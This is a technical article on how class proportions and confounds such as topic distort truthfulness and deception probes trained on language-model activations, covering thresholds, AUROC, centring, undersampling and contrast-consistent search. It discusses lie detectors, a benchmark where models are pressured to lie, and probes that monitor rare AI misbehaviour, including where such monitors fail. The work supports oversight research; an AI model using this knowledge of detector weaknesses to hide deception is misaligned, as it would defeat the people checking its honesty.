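# Class balance and base rates as hidden confounds in truthfulness probes

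## What a truth probe is and where class proportions enter

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build one without changing the model. They run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through it, record the activations, and fit a simple rule that separates the true statements from the false ones. The features the rule responds to depend heavily on how many of the statements are true, how truth is spread over topics and sentence types, and what else correlates with truth.

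According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them to the truth of statements in language models in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes can fail even on negated sentences.

People want truth probes to catch a model lying and to read out what it knows regardless of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among several, for which a moderate signal is good enough. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They judge the strong hope well out of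 reach for current methods.

### From activations to a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Anyone who trains a probe must therefore first choose which layer and token to take activations from.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose which layer and token to read by experiment. They gave a model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how much the model's preference between the words TRUE and FALSE changed. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and the full stop after it, and they interpreted this group as representing the statement's truth. In LLaMA-2-13B they read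 layer 15 at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Middle layers usually work best. Probe accuracy peaks there in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier that reached 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

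A linear probe turns an activation x into a score, θ·x + b, where θ is the probe direction and b is a constant. The probe labels a statement true when the score passes a threshold, usually zero. There are two common ways to find θ. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The difference-of-means method sets θ to the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means about as accurate in larger models. In seven of eight conditions, shifting activations along it also changed the model's TRUE and FALSE answers more than shifting them along the directions found by other methods.

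Both methods are supervised, meaning that they need labels. The best-known unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses contrast pairs, which are two versions of one text with opposite answers. It searches for a direction that classifies one version as true and the other as false. Class proportions can still affect a method that doesn't use labels, because somebody chose the texts.

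Class proportions first enter through the threshold. Marks and Tegmark centre their data by subtracting the average activation from every example, and then leave out the constant b. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes the same method. This method puts the threshold at the average of the whole set. If half the statements are true, that average lies midway between the true mean and the false mean, which is where one would want it. If 90% are true, it lies nine tenths of the way from the false mean to the true mean, and a large share of true statements fall on the wrong side. Logistic regression with a free b errs the other way, because it fits b to the training mix. A probe trained on mostly true statements then labels too many statements true once the mix changes.

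### What the measures register

Researchers mostly report one of three measures. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, writes it in a form that exposes the problem:

accuracy = TPR × p + TNR × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of positives (true statements, for a truth probe), TPR is the share of true statements that the probe labels true, and TNR is the share of false statements that it labels false. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR and does not include p. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, and it involves neither p nor a threshold.

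Suppose a hypothetical probe correctly labels 90% of true statements and 70% of false ones. Its scores are bell-shaped with equal spread in the two classes, and only the proportion of true to false statements in the test set changes.

| True statements per 100 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of labelling everything true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 0.90 | 50% |
| 90 | 88% | 80% | 0.90 | 90% |
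| 10 | 72% | 80% | 0.90 | 10% |

In the middle row, the probe reaches its highest accuracy but is still less accurate than a rule that ignores the statement. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the pattern in the AUROC column by simulation. They drew 10,000 cases at a time, a thousand times over, with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1. The median AUROC was the same at all three ratios, but precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, changed drastically.

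All of this holds for a fixed probe, but refitting the probe on the new mix can change its TPR and TNR. Li took records of 6,214 people arrested in one Florida county and varied the share who reoffended from 8% to 83%, while keeping the size of the set constant. At the low end, the classifiers found almost none of the reoffenders and cleared almost everyone else. At the high end, they found almost all of the reoffenders and cleared almost no one else. TPR and TNR both changed because the threshold shifted with the training data. AUROC varied least of the measures Li compared.

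AUROC is not always the best metric to report, because a detector in use needs a threshold and AUROC does not measure performance at any particular one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how separable honest and deceptive activations are, but acknowledges that real deployments need strict limits on false alarms. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives under such limits. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth probe fitted on statements about cities and Spanish translations reached a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models, but its median true positive rate was 0.50 when false positives were held to 1%.

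### Three proportions that look alike

"Is the dataset balanced?" can be a question about three different things.

The overall base rate is the share of true statements in the whole set. The question balance is the share of yes/no questions whose correct answer is yes. Group base rates are the shares of true statements within each topic, sentence type or source. A dataset can have equal numbers of true and false statements overall and still be badly skewed on the other two measures.

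BoolQ, a set of 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, shows how an imbalance in answers can become a difference in base rates between groups of texts. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that the answer to 62.31% of the training questions is yes. If each of these questions is made into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", exactly half of the texts are correct, so the overall base rate is 50%. But 62% of the texts ending in "yes" are correct, against 38% of those ending in "no", so a rule that uses only the last word can reach 62% accuracy.

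The share of yes answers also varies by topic. A member of the BoolQ team sorted 200 of the questions by hand, and the share ranged from 54.5% for sports to 87.5% for fictional events, though the latter is only seven out of eight questions and deserves little weight. Clark and colleagues point out that knowing the topic does not help anyone do better than always answering yes, because yes is the more common answer in every topic. This is true for accuracy, but knowing the topic can raise AUROC. Ranking those 200 questions only by their topic's share of yes answers gives an AUROC of about 0.58, where chance is 0.5.

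A more extreme example, with made-up proportions, shows the danger. It uses two kinds of statement from Marks and Tegmark, one about cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam") and one about translations ("The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'"). Of 100 city statements, 90 are true, and of 100 translation statements, 10 are true. The dataset therefore has 100 true and 100 false statements and passes a check of overall balance. But a probe that detects only the topic, and labels every city statement true and every translation statement false, is right about 90 statements of each kind, so its accuracy is 90%.

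Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal that the probe tracks topic instead of truth, since the probe labels 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones correctly. AUROC doesn't reveal it either. In a random pair of one true and one false statement, the true one is about a city and the false one about a translation 81% of the time, and the two share a topic and tie 18% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Accuracy within a single topic is also 90%, because, for example, labeling every city statement true is right 90% of the time. The failure only appears when balanced accuracy or AUROC is computed separately for each topic, which gives exactly 50% and 0.5.

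Undersampling the larger class can't help either, because the two classes are the same size. Using equal numbers of true and false statements within each topic would work, but it would leave at most 40 of the 200 statements, because there are only 10 false city statements and 10 true translations.

A real probe would rarely rely on topic alone. If the activations carry a noisy signal of truth and a clear signal of topic, the fitted probe will generally use both, and Bayes's rule describes how to weigh them. In this set, a city statement starts at odds of nine to one in favour of being true, and a translation at nine to one against. A false city statement will therefore be labelled "false" only if the evidence of its falsehood is stronger than nine to one. Most blatant falsehoods may well meet that threshold, but borderline ones won't, and those are the statements people would consult a probe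 about.

### Confounds and the three faults

Topic is a confound here. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target, and is encoded in the data. Their example is a classifier that predicts gender from brain scans. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so the classifier can succeed using size alone, without detecting local differences in brain structure.

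All three conditions matter. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes the same idea using data X, target y and confound z. The confound can cause trouble when z is related to both X and y. For truth probes, X is the activations and y is truth. Language models encode topic, wording and sentence form, so X and z are almost always related. Whoever assembles the statements controls how z relates to y. The paper proposes testing on a subset in which y and z are independent, which in the example means those 40 statements.

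Whether a confound does harm depends on the purpose. Snoek and colleagues note that the extra cue can be welcome if someone only wants accurate predictions on data with the same correlations. Truth probes are seldom meant for such data, because people fit them on simple statements about capitals and vocabulary and hope to use them on something quite different.

Skewed proportions can produce three distinct faults, and each calls for a different repair.

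A wrong threshold is the mildest of these problems. The direction still separates true from false statements, so AUROC is high, but balanced accuracy is lower because the cut is in the wrong place. If the invented probe from the table were centred on a set that is 90% true and given no constant, it would recognise only 57% of the true statements. Its overall accuracy would be 61%, although its AUROC would still be 0.90. A cut midway between the class means would raise accuracy to 82%. Fixing the share of statements labelled true in advance can also misplace the threshold. For a comparison method based on prompting, Marks and Tegmark chose the threshold that labels half of the statements true, which gained them a few percentage points. On a set with 90 true statements in 100, that rule would get at least 40 wrong. Thresholds can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to class balance. Cooney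 and colleagues found an error in the threshold code released with a well-known deception probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

A probe whose direction is wrong needs different training data, because moving the threshold can't fix it. Such a probe ranks statements by a feature that correlated with truth in training, so its AUROC falls toward 0.5 or below it on data where that correlation is missing or reversed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on city and translation statements and tested them where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The AUROCs were 0.070 and 0.105, which means the probes ranked the wrong answers above the right ones nearly every time.

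The third error is in interpreting the score, and it can happen even with a good probe. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and got 62.9% and 62.5% on BoolQ. These scores are barely above the 62.31% that Clark and colleagues give for always answering yes, though they would suggest modest knowledge if compared with 50%. On a science quiz that paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, the same kind of probe reached 78.8% and 88.6%, and there 50% is the right baseline.

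Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a general rule. Every probe score needs a floor, which is what some declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows. The informative quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the achievable score that the probe recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Without the ceiling, the drop in R² could be mistaken for a degraded representation. Accuracy can be adjusted in a similar way. In the city and translation set, topic alone gives a floor of 90%, so a probe that scores 92% has recovered a fifth of the gap between the floor and 100%. If half the statements in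 each topic had been true, the floor would have been 50%, and a score of 92% would have recovered 84% of the gap.

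## Supervised probes trained on unequal numbers of true and false statements

If a training set has nine true statements for every false one, and every topic, template and source has that same ratio, a probe can't infer truth from those features. If nothing else in the set correlates with truth either, any problems come from the unequal counts alone. Under textbook assumptions, the unequal counts change only the constant b in a linear probe, not its direction.

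### How the class ratio enters the score

Bayes's rule gives the odds that a statement with activation x is true. In logarithms:

ln [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = ln [p / (1 − p)] + ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Here p is the base rate of true statements, f₁ and f₀ are the densities of activations among true and false statements, and f₁/f₀ is the likelihood ratio. Adding more true statements to the set raises p but doesn't change how activations are distributed among true statements, so the last term stays the same. In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) builds a method for classifiers in general on the long-known fact that an estimate of the likelihood ratio remains valid under any class ratio, and only the cut-off has to move.

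Now suppose that both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus ½(x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ). When one subtracts the expression for false statements from the one for true statements, the part that is quadratic in x cancels, because Σ is the same in both. A linear score θ·x + b remains, with

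θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = −½ θ·(μ₁ + μ₀) + ln [p / (1 − p)]

The base rate appears only in b, where it adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of true to false statements. This is 0 when half the statements are true, 2.2 when 90% are true, and 4.6 when 99% are true.

The harm from a shift of 2.2 depends on how well the activations separate the classes. Suppose the true statements cluster around +1 on a line and the false ones around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best threshold for balanced data is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of each class. A 90% majority of true statements moves the threshold to −0.27, so the probe labels 7.3% of the false statements true and only 0.5% of the true ones false. With a standard deviation of 1, the same shift moves the threshold to −1.1, past the centre of the false cluster, and the share of false statements labelled true rises from 16% to 54%. Both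 shifted thresholds minimise the total number of errors on data with the same nine-to-one mix, but not on data with a different mix.

Real activations seem close enough to Gaussian for this to be a useful guide. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) projected the activations of three language models onto probe directions and checked the shape of each class separately. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within ±1 in 79%. Most of the heavy tails came from one dataset, on sycophantic lying. But the assumption also requires both classes to have equal spread, and this is the part that prevents p from affecting the probe's direction.

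### When the direction moves as well

If true and false statements vary in different ways, no single covariance matrix Σ describes both. The usual substitute is a weighted average, pΣ₁ + (1 − p)Σ₀, where p is the fraction of true statements, so θ depends on the class ratio.

In an invented example, the class means differ by 1 along each of two axes. True statements have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, and for false statements these variances are swapped. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the fitted direction lies at 45 degrees to the first axis. With 90% true statements it lies at 19 degrees, because the weighted average of the two classes' variances now mostly reflects the true statements, which vary less along the first axis. AUROC falls only from 0.74 to 0.72, so a fairly large rotation can have little effect on it. Logistic regression has no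 such simple formula, but the cause is similar. The ideal boundary is curved, the class ratio moves it, and the best straight approximation has a different slope in the new position.

The difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, contains neither a covariance nor p, so given enough data, its direction doesn't depend on the class ratio, whatever the shapes of the two class distributions. This is an advantage of the method that people seem to rarely mention.

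Regularisation can also make the probe's direction depend on the ratio of true to false statements. A probe usually has thousands of weights and often fewer training statements than that, so some direction separates the training set perfectly. Marks and Tegmark note that logistic regression then converges towards the separator with the widest gap between the two classes. Only the statements closest to the gap determine this separator, and the formula for b above no longer applies. In practice, people add a penalty on large weights. Ten false statements among 990 true ones then contribute so little to the total loss that the fit may have small weights and a large constant, rather than a direction that classifies those ten correctly.

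Too few examples of one class also make the direction noisy, which matters most when deciding whether to discard data. Unequal base rates across groups change the direction too, as in the city and translation example, because topic then helps predict whether a statement is true.

### The assumption inside centring

Marks and Tegmark centre their data and omit the bias term b because they are interested in truth directions, but the resulting threshold is right only for classes of equal size. Their theorem relating the difference of means to logistic regression explicitly assumes that the class means are at θ and −θ, with the origin midway between them, but they do not state this condition in their practical recipe.

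In the one-dimensional example with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% true statements, the overall mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Subtracting it moves the center of the true cluster from 1 to 0.2 and the center of the false cluster from −1 to −1.8, but the probe's threshold stays at zero.

| Threshold | Position before centring | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
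| Midpoint of the two class means | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Fitted constant, 90% true | −0.27 | 0.5% | 7.3% |
| Overall mean, no constant, 90% true | 0.8 | 34% | 0.02% |

AUROC is 0.998 in every row. The two faulty thresholds err in opposite directions, and the centred probe's is much worse. That probe is 69% accurate on its own training mix, where labelling every statement true would give 90%.

The threshold also depends on which mean the experimenter subtracts from the test data. Subtracting the training mean leaves the threshold where the training mix put it, while subtracting the test set's own mean makes it depend on the test mix instead. In the second case, a probe trained on data that is 90% true would misclassify only 2.3% of a balanced test set, but a probe trained on balanced data would reject 34% of the true statements in a test set that is 90% true. A statement's classification would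 also depend on the other statements tested with it, and a statement tested alone would land exactly on the threshold.

A decent reason to subtract the test set's own mean anyway is that this removes the offset between topics. Sentences about Spanish words occupy a different region of activation space from sentences about cities, whether or not they are true. Subtracting the training mean instead might leave a whole test set on one side of the threshold.

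For their plots, Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's own mean. They don't specify which mean they subtract from the test sets when they measure accuracy, though the natural reading is that they do the same. The choice hardly affects their results because they balanced the data. They wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and removed the surplus true statements from CommonClaim, a set of claims that GPT-3 generated and people labelled. For sentences that join two city statements with "and", they made each part true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that both parts are true half the time. The choice of mean could matter more for researchers who apply the method to existing datasets, which may not be balanced.

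Other studies avoid the problem by not fixing a threshold in advance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports its transfer results as AUROC. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 blog post comparing some 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, counts a probe as correct when it scores the right answer to a question above a wrong one. For two datasets that don't group answers by question, it uses the threshold that works best on the ROC curve (the plot of true against false positive rates from which AUROC is computed). From about the thirteenth layer on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that training directly on the target dataset would give. This is evidence about the probes' directions, and someone who had to choose a threshold in advance, without labels from the new dataset, should expect lower accuracy.

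Contrast-consistent search uses centring too, for a different purpose and with different side effects.

### What undersampling repairs, and its price

Undersampling to equal numbers of true and false statements corrects both thresholds, because the term ln [p/(1 − p)] becomes zero and the overall mean returns to the midpoint between the class means. It also gives the two covariances equal weight in the average. It does not correct skewed groups, as in the city and translation example.

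The price is noise. Along any direction, the variance of the estimated difference in means is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false statements. With 10 examples of one class and 990 of the other, this is 0.10. Discarding 980 examples to reach 10 against 10 raises it to 0.20. So undersampling doubles the variance here, but no quantity of additional majority examples could have brought it below 0.10, since the ten rare ones set the floor. A set of 500 against 500 would have 0.004.

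The effect on probe performance depends on how many dimensions the noise spreads over. Ying and colleagues estimate that their truth data has an effective dimensionality below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Suppose it is 100 and the class means are two standard deviations apart. A perfect direction would then reach an AUROC of 0.92, while a difference-of-means probe trained on 10 examples of each class would get about 0.72. Keeping 1,750 examples of the common class and 10 of the rare one raises that to 0.77. With 100 rare examples, the gain is smaller, from 0.88 to 0.90, because there is less noise left to remove.

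One can often correct for class imbalance without discarding examples. For a difference-of-means probe, it is enough to set the threshold at the average of the two class means instead of the overall mean. For logistic regression, one can weight each example's loss by the inverse of its class frequency, which gives both classes equal total weight. In large samples, this removes the same term from b as undersampling does.

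All of these methods leave a probe whose probabilities are right for a balanced world. Suppose the training mix, after resampling or weighting, has a base rate of p_train, and the data the probe will meet has p_use. If the probe reports a probability q, the corrected value is

q′ = q·r / (q·r + (1 − q)·s), with r = p_use / p_train and s = (1 − p_use) / (1 − p_train)

If a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, it should give it 50% when only one statement in ten is true. For a logistic probe, the correction adds ln [p_use/(1 − p_use)] − ln [p_train/(1 − p_train)] to the bias b, where p_train and p_use are the fractions of true statements in training and in use. This does not change the ranking of statements or the AUROC.

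Setting the threshold requires a value for p_use. Alsulaimawi proposes estimating it as data arrives, from the classifier's most confident predictions, and works out conditions under which this circular procedure converges. The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In Alsulaimawi's formulation, the right cut-off for the likelihood ratio is the imbalance ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two errors' severity. Leaving a balanced threshold in place on data that is 90% true is therefore the best choice if accepting a false statement is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. The user may want that weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

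Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how resampling without the correction affects the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without resampling and 0.186 after undersampling. On the most skewed dataset, with 70 majority examples for each minority one, it rose from 0.008 to 0.395. The experiments used five tabular datasets and two kinds of tree-based classifier, so they apply to probes only by analogy.

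Liu attributes that last jump mainly to the tiny training set of around 50 examples, because a control model trained on a balanced subsample of the same size had a gap of 0.397. But the control set had the same wrong base rate because it was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the base rate from that of the small training set. The wrong base rate would be enough by itself to explain the jump. Where 1.4% of cases are positive, a classifier that learned nothing from balanced data would predict about 50% for every case, giving a gap of almost 0.49.

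Class weights barely affected calibration in Liu's experiments, with a gap of 0.058. The same may not hold for a linear probe, because weighting the loss shifts the constant b as much as undersampling does and so requires the same correction.

The formula works only if resampling changed nothing but the class ratio, which is a limitation when data are scarce. SMOTE, a common technique that creates minority examples by interpolating between real ones, also changes the distribution of examples within the minority class. When Liu applied the formula after SMOTE, the gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Refitting the probabilities on held-out labelled data reduced it to 0.026.

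### A handful of positives against thousands of negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested on real activations whether to keep the surplus examples from the larger class. They were motivated by monitoring, where a developer may have unlimited examples of a model behaving well but only one to three confirmed cases of it misbehaving. The positives in their experiments are therefore the rare cases of misbehavior.

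In one task, the probes had to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection from the layer 20 activations of Gemma-2-9b. The other task used MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers neutral questions that establish what it believes, and is then pressured to answer dishonestly. The probes for this task used activations from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both tasks included only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would have to detect the target property and not the model's ignorance.

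They compared thirteen probes of four types:

- linear probes
- linear probes on 1,024 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features
- cosine similarity probes, which check whether an activation points more towards the average positive or the average negative
- an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token

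The first three types came in four versions, depending on how they combined the tokens of a text. The linear and autoencoder probes used a class-weighted loss, which worked better than sampling examples of the rare class more often.

Each probe was trained once with as many negatives as positives and once with a large fixed number of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). The table shows the average change from using the large fixed number, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate.

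| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron-Spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On familiar data, the AUROC gain is around 0.05 with a few positives and close to zero with a hundred, as expected from the noise calculation. The gain in recall on MASK doesn't shrink in the same way as the number of positives grows.

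The results on text messages are less encouraging. Tyagi and Heimersheim call them inconclusive, and the differences are small, but three of the four are losses. Less noise alone shouldn't make a probe transfer worse. A plausible explanation is that the extra negatives were all ordinary Enron mail, so the probes learned what is peculiar to Enron mail. If so, the value of extra negatives depends on how varied they are.

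All the test sets were half positive and half negative. AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate don't depend on that proportion or on b, so the experiment compares directions but doesn't test how to choose a threshold. It also doesn't measure what share of alarms would be real when positives are rare. That share can be very low even for a good probe.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make up for the shortage of positives by giving GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asking for new ones. Doubling the number of positives this way was best for the top five probes, adding 0.026 to AUROC and 0.104 to recall, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all thirteen probes, tripling was best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from, though the autoencoder probes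 kept improving. It fell most for the cosine similarity probes, perhaps because many similar synthetic emails shift the average positive towards the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were near-copies of one another.

As with SMOTE, synthetic positives change f₁ as well as the class ratio, so there is no reason to expect the simple correction to restore the probabilities. Spam is also easy for a language model to imitate. If a kind of misbehaviour had been seen only twice, it would be hard to check whether synthetic cases were realistic, and the misbehaving model might be the only system able to produce good ones.

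Larger models mostly needed fewer positive examples. In the Qwen3 family, this trend was clearest with one to ten examples, though on text messages some probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Class ratios in comparisons between probes

The class ratio of a test set can also distort a measure of how similar two probes are. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of activation space alike, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead weights directions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

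similarity(u, v) = u·Σv / √(u·Σu × v·Σv)

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one measure of the similarity between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on the target dataset predicted the first probe's AUROC on the target with an R² of 0.98. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted it with an R² of 0.56.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte explain in their follow-up why the relation is nearly a straight line and why this depends on balanced classes. The total covariance of a test set is the within-class covariance plus p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the fraction of true statements and δ is the difference between the class means. The factor p(1 − p), which does not appear in AUROC, is 0.25 for a balanced set, 0.09 when 90% of the statements are true and about 0.01 when 99% are.

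Their formula gives a similarity of 0.71 for a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on a balanced test set that the best probe separates almost perfectly. With the same AUROC, the probe's similarity is 0.51 if 90% of the statements are true and 0.20 if 99% are. Someone who had learned the relation on balanced data would take 0.51 to mean an AUROC of about 0.80. In a simulation that mixed positive shares of 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.4%, R² fell to 0.84. The real datasets in the study were all roughly balanced, so the problem didn't arise there. Giving the two classes equal weight when computing the covariance would remove the factor's dependence on p.

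## Contrast-consistent search on questions that mostly have the same answer

One of the preparatory steps in contrast-consistent search (CCS) works as intended only if about half of the questions have the answer "yes". CCS uses no labels, so its users can't count the true and false statements and correct for an imbalance, as they could with a supervised probe.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced CCS to find a language model's latent knowledge when human labels might be wrong or unavailable. The method starts from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. Few features other than truth follow this rule, so a direction in activation space that always classifies the two answers oppositely is a candidate for truth.

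### From questions to a probe

The experimenter turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No". The experimenter then runs both versions through the model and records the activation at the last token, which Burns and colleagues normally took from the last layer.

The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the experimenter subtracts the average activation of all yes-versions (μ⁺) from each yes-version, and the average of all no-versions (μ⁻) from each no-version:

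x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺

x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, q = σ(θ·x̃ + b), where the logistic function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. With q⁺ for the yes-version and q⁻ for the no-version, training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [q⁺ − (1 − q⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(q⁺, q⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimise it. The confidence loss is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero, so it penalises that probe. A probe that calls everything false would minimise the confidence loss, but the consistency loss penalises it. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

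To answer a question, one checks whether the average of q⁺ and 1 − q⁻ is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this reduces to

θ·(x̃⁺ − x̃⁻) > 0

So the answer depends only on whether the yes-version lies further along the probe direction than the no-version. The constant b cancels, so unlike in logistic regression, it can't shift the answers to fit a skewed training mix.

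Neither loss specifies which end of the direction means "true", since a consistent probe fits equally well with all its answers reversed. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that with this choice, even untrained random probes score above 50%. In experiments by Fry and colleagues, random probes averaged 64%, and 73% on one model.

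Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If two statements get opposite verdicts, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever verdict the combined statement gets is therefore the one that means "false". Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

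CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

As in the BoolQ example, contrast pairs fix the overall base rate at 50% but not the question balance. Burns and colleagues made the question balance 50% too by balancing the labels of every dataset before sampling, which requires labels. Balance also helped the prompting method, whose accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.2% when they set its threshold so that half of its predictions went to each answer.

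### What centring removes from a skewed set

Angsten and Hays noticed the hidden assumption while trying to replicate the original results, and they describe it in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). They explain the problem with diagrams, but its size follows from a little algebra.

Suppose that truth adds +1 to the activation of a true statement along some direction, and −1 to that of a false one. The last word adds a to every yes-version and c to every no-version. Let p be the share of yes-questions, meaning questions whose correct answer is yes. The yes-version of a yes-question is then at a + 1 and its no-version at c − 1. For a no-question, the positions are a − 1 and c + 1. The two averages are

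μ⁺ = a + (2p − 1)

μ⁻ = c − (2p − 1)

Subtracting them removes a and c, as intended. It also removes 2p − 1, the average truth of the yes-versions, which is zero only when p is one half. The separation between the two versions of a yes-question becomes

[1 − (2p − 1)] − [−1 + (2p − 1)] = 4(1 − p)

and the separation for a no-question becomes 4p in the opposite direction. In a balanced set both are 2. The variance of the separations along the truth direction is

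p·[4(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)·(4p)² = 16p(1 − p)

This is 4 in a balanced set, so imbalance multiplies the variance by 4p(1 − p).

If every statement followed this pattern exactly, a probe along the truth direction would still classify every question correctly as long as p was below 1, because a small separation has the same sign as a large one. Real pairs vary, so the table adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each separation. It also assumes CCS has found exactly the right direction. The second row uses the question balance of BoolQ.

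| Yes-questions | Separation, yes-questions | Separation, no-questions | Variance relative to balanced set | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |
| 62% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 96% | 62% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 69% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 52% | 99% |

A moderate imbalance like BoolQ's lowers the probe's accuracy only slightly. But when 90% of the answers are yes, the probe does much worse than always answering yes. It gets 34% of the yes-questions wrong but almost none of the no-questions.

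The two groups of questions are still 4 apart in every row, so the AUROC stays at 0.998. The problem is again a wrong threshold, and moving it from 0 to −1.6 would restore 98% accuracy in the 90% row. But someone without labels wouldn't know that the threshold needed moving, or how far.

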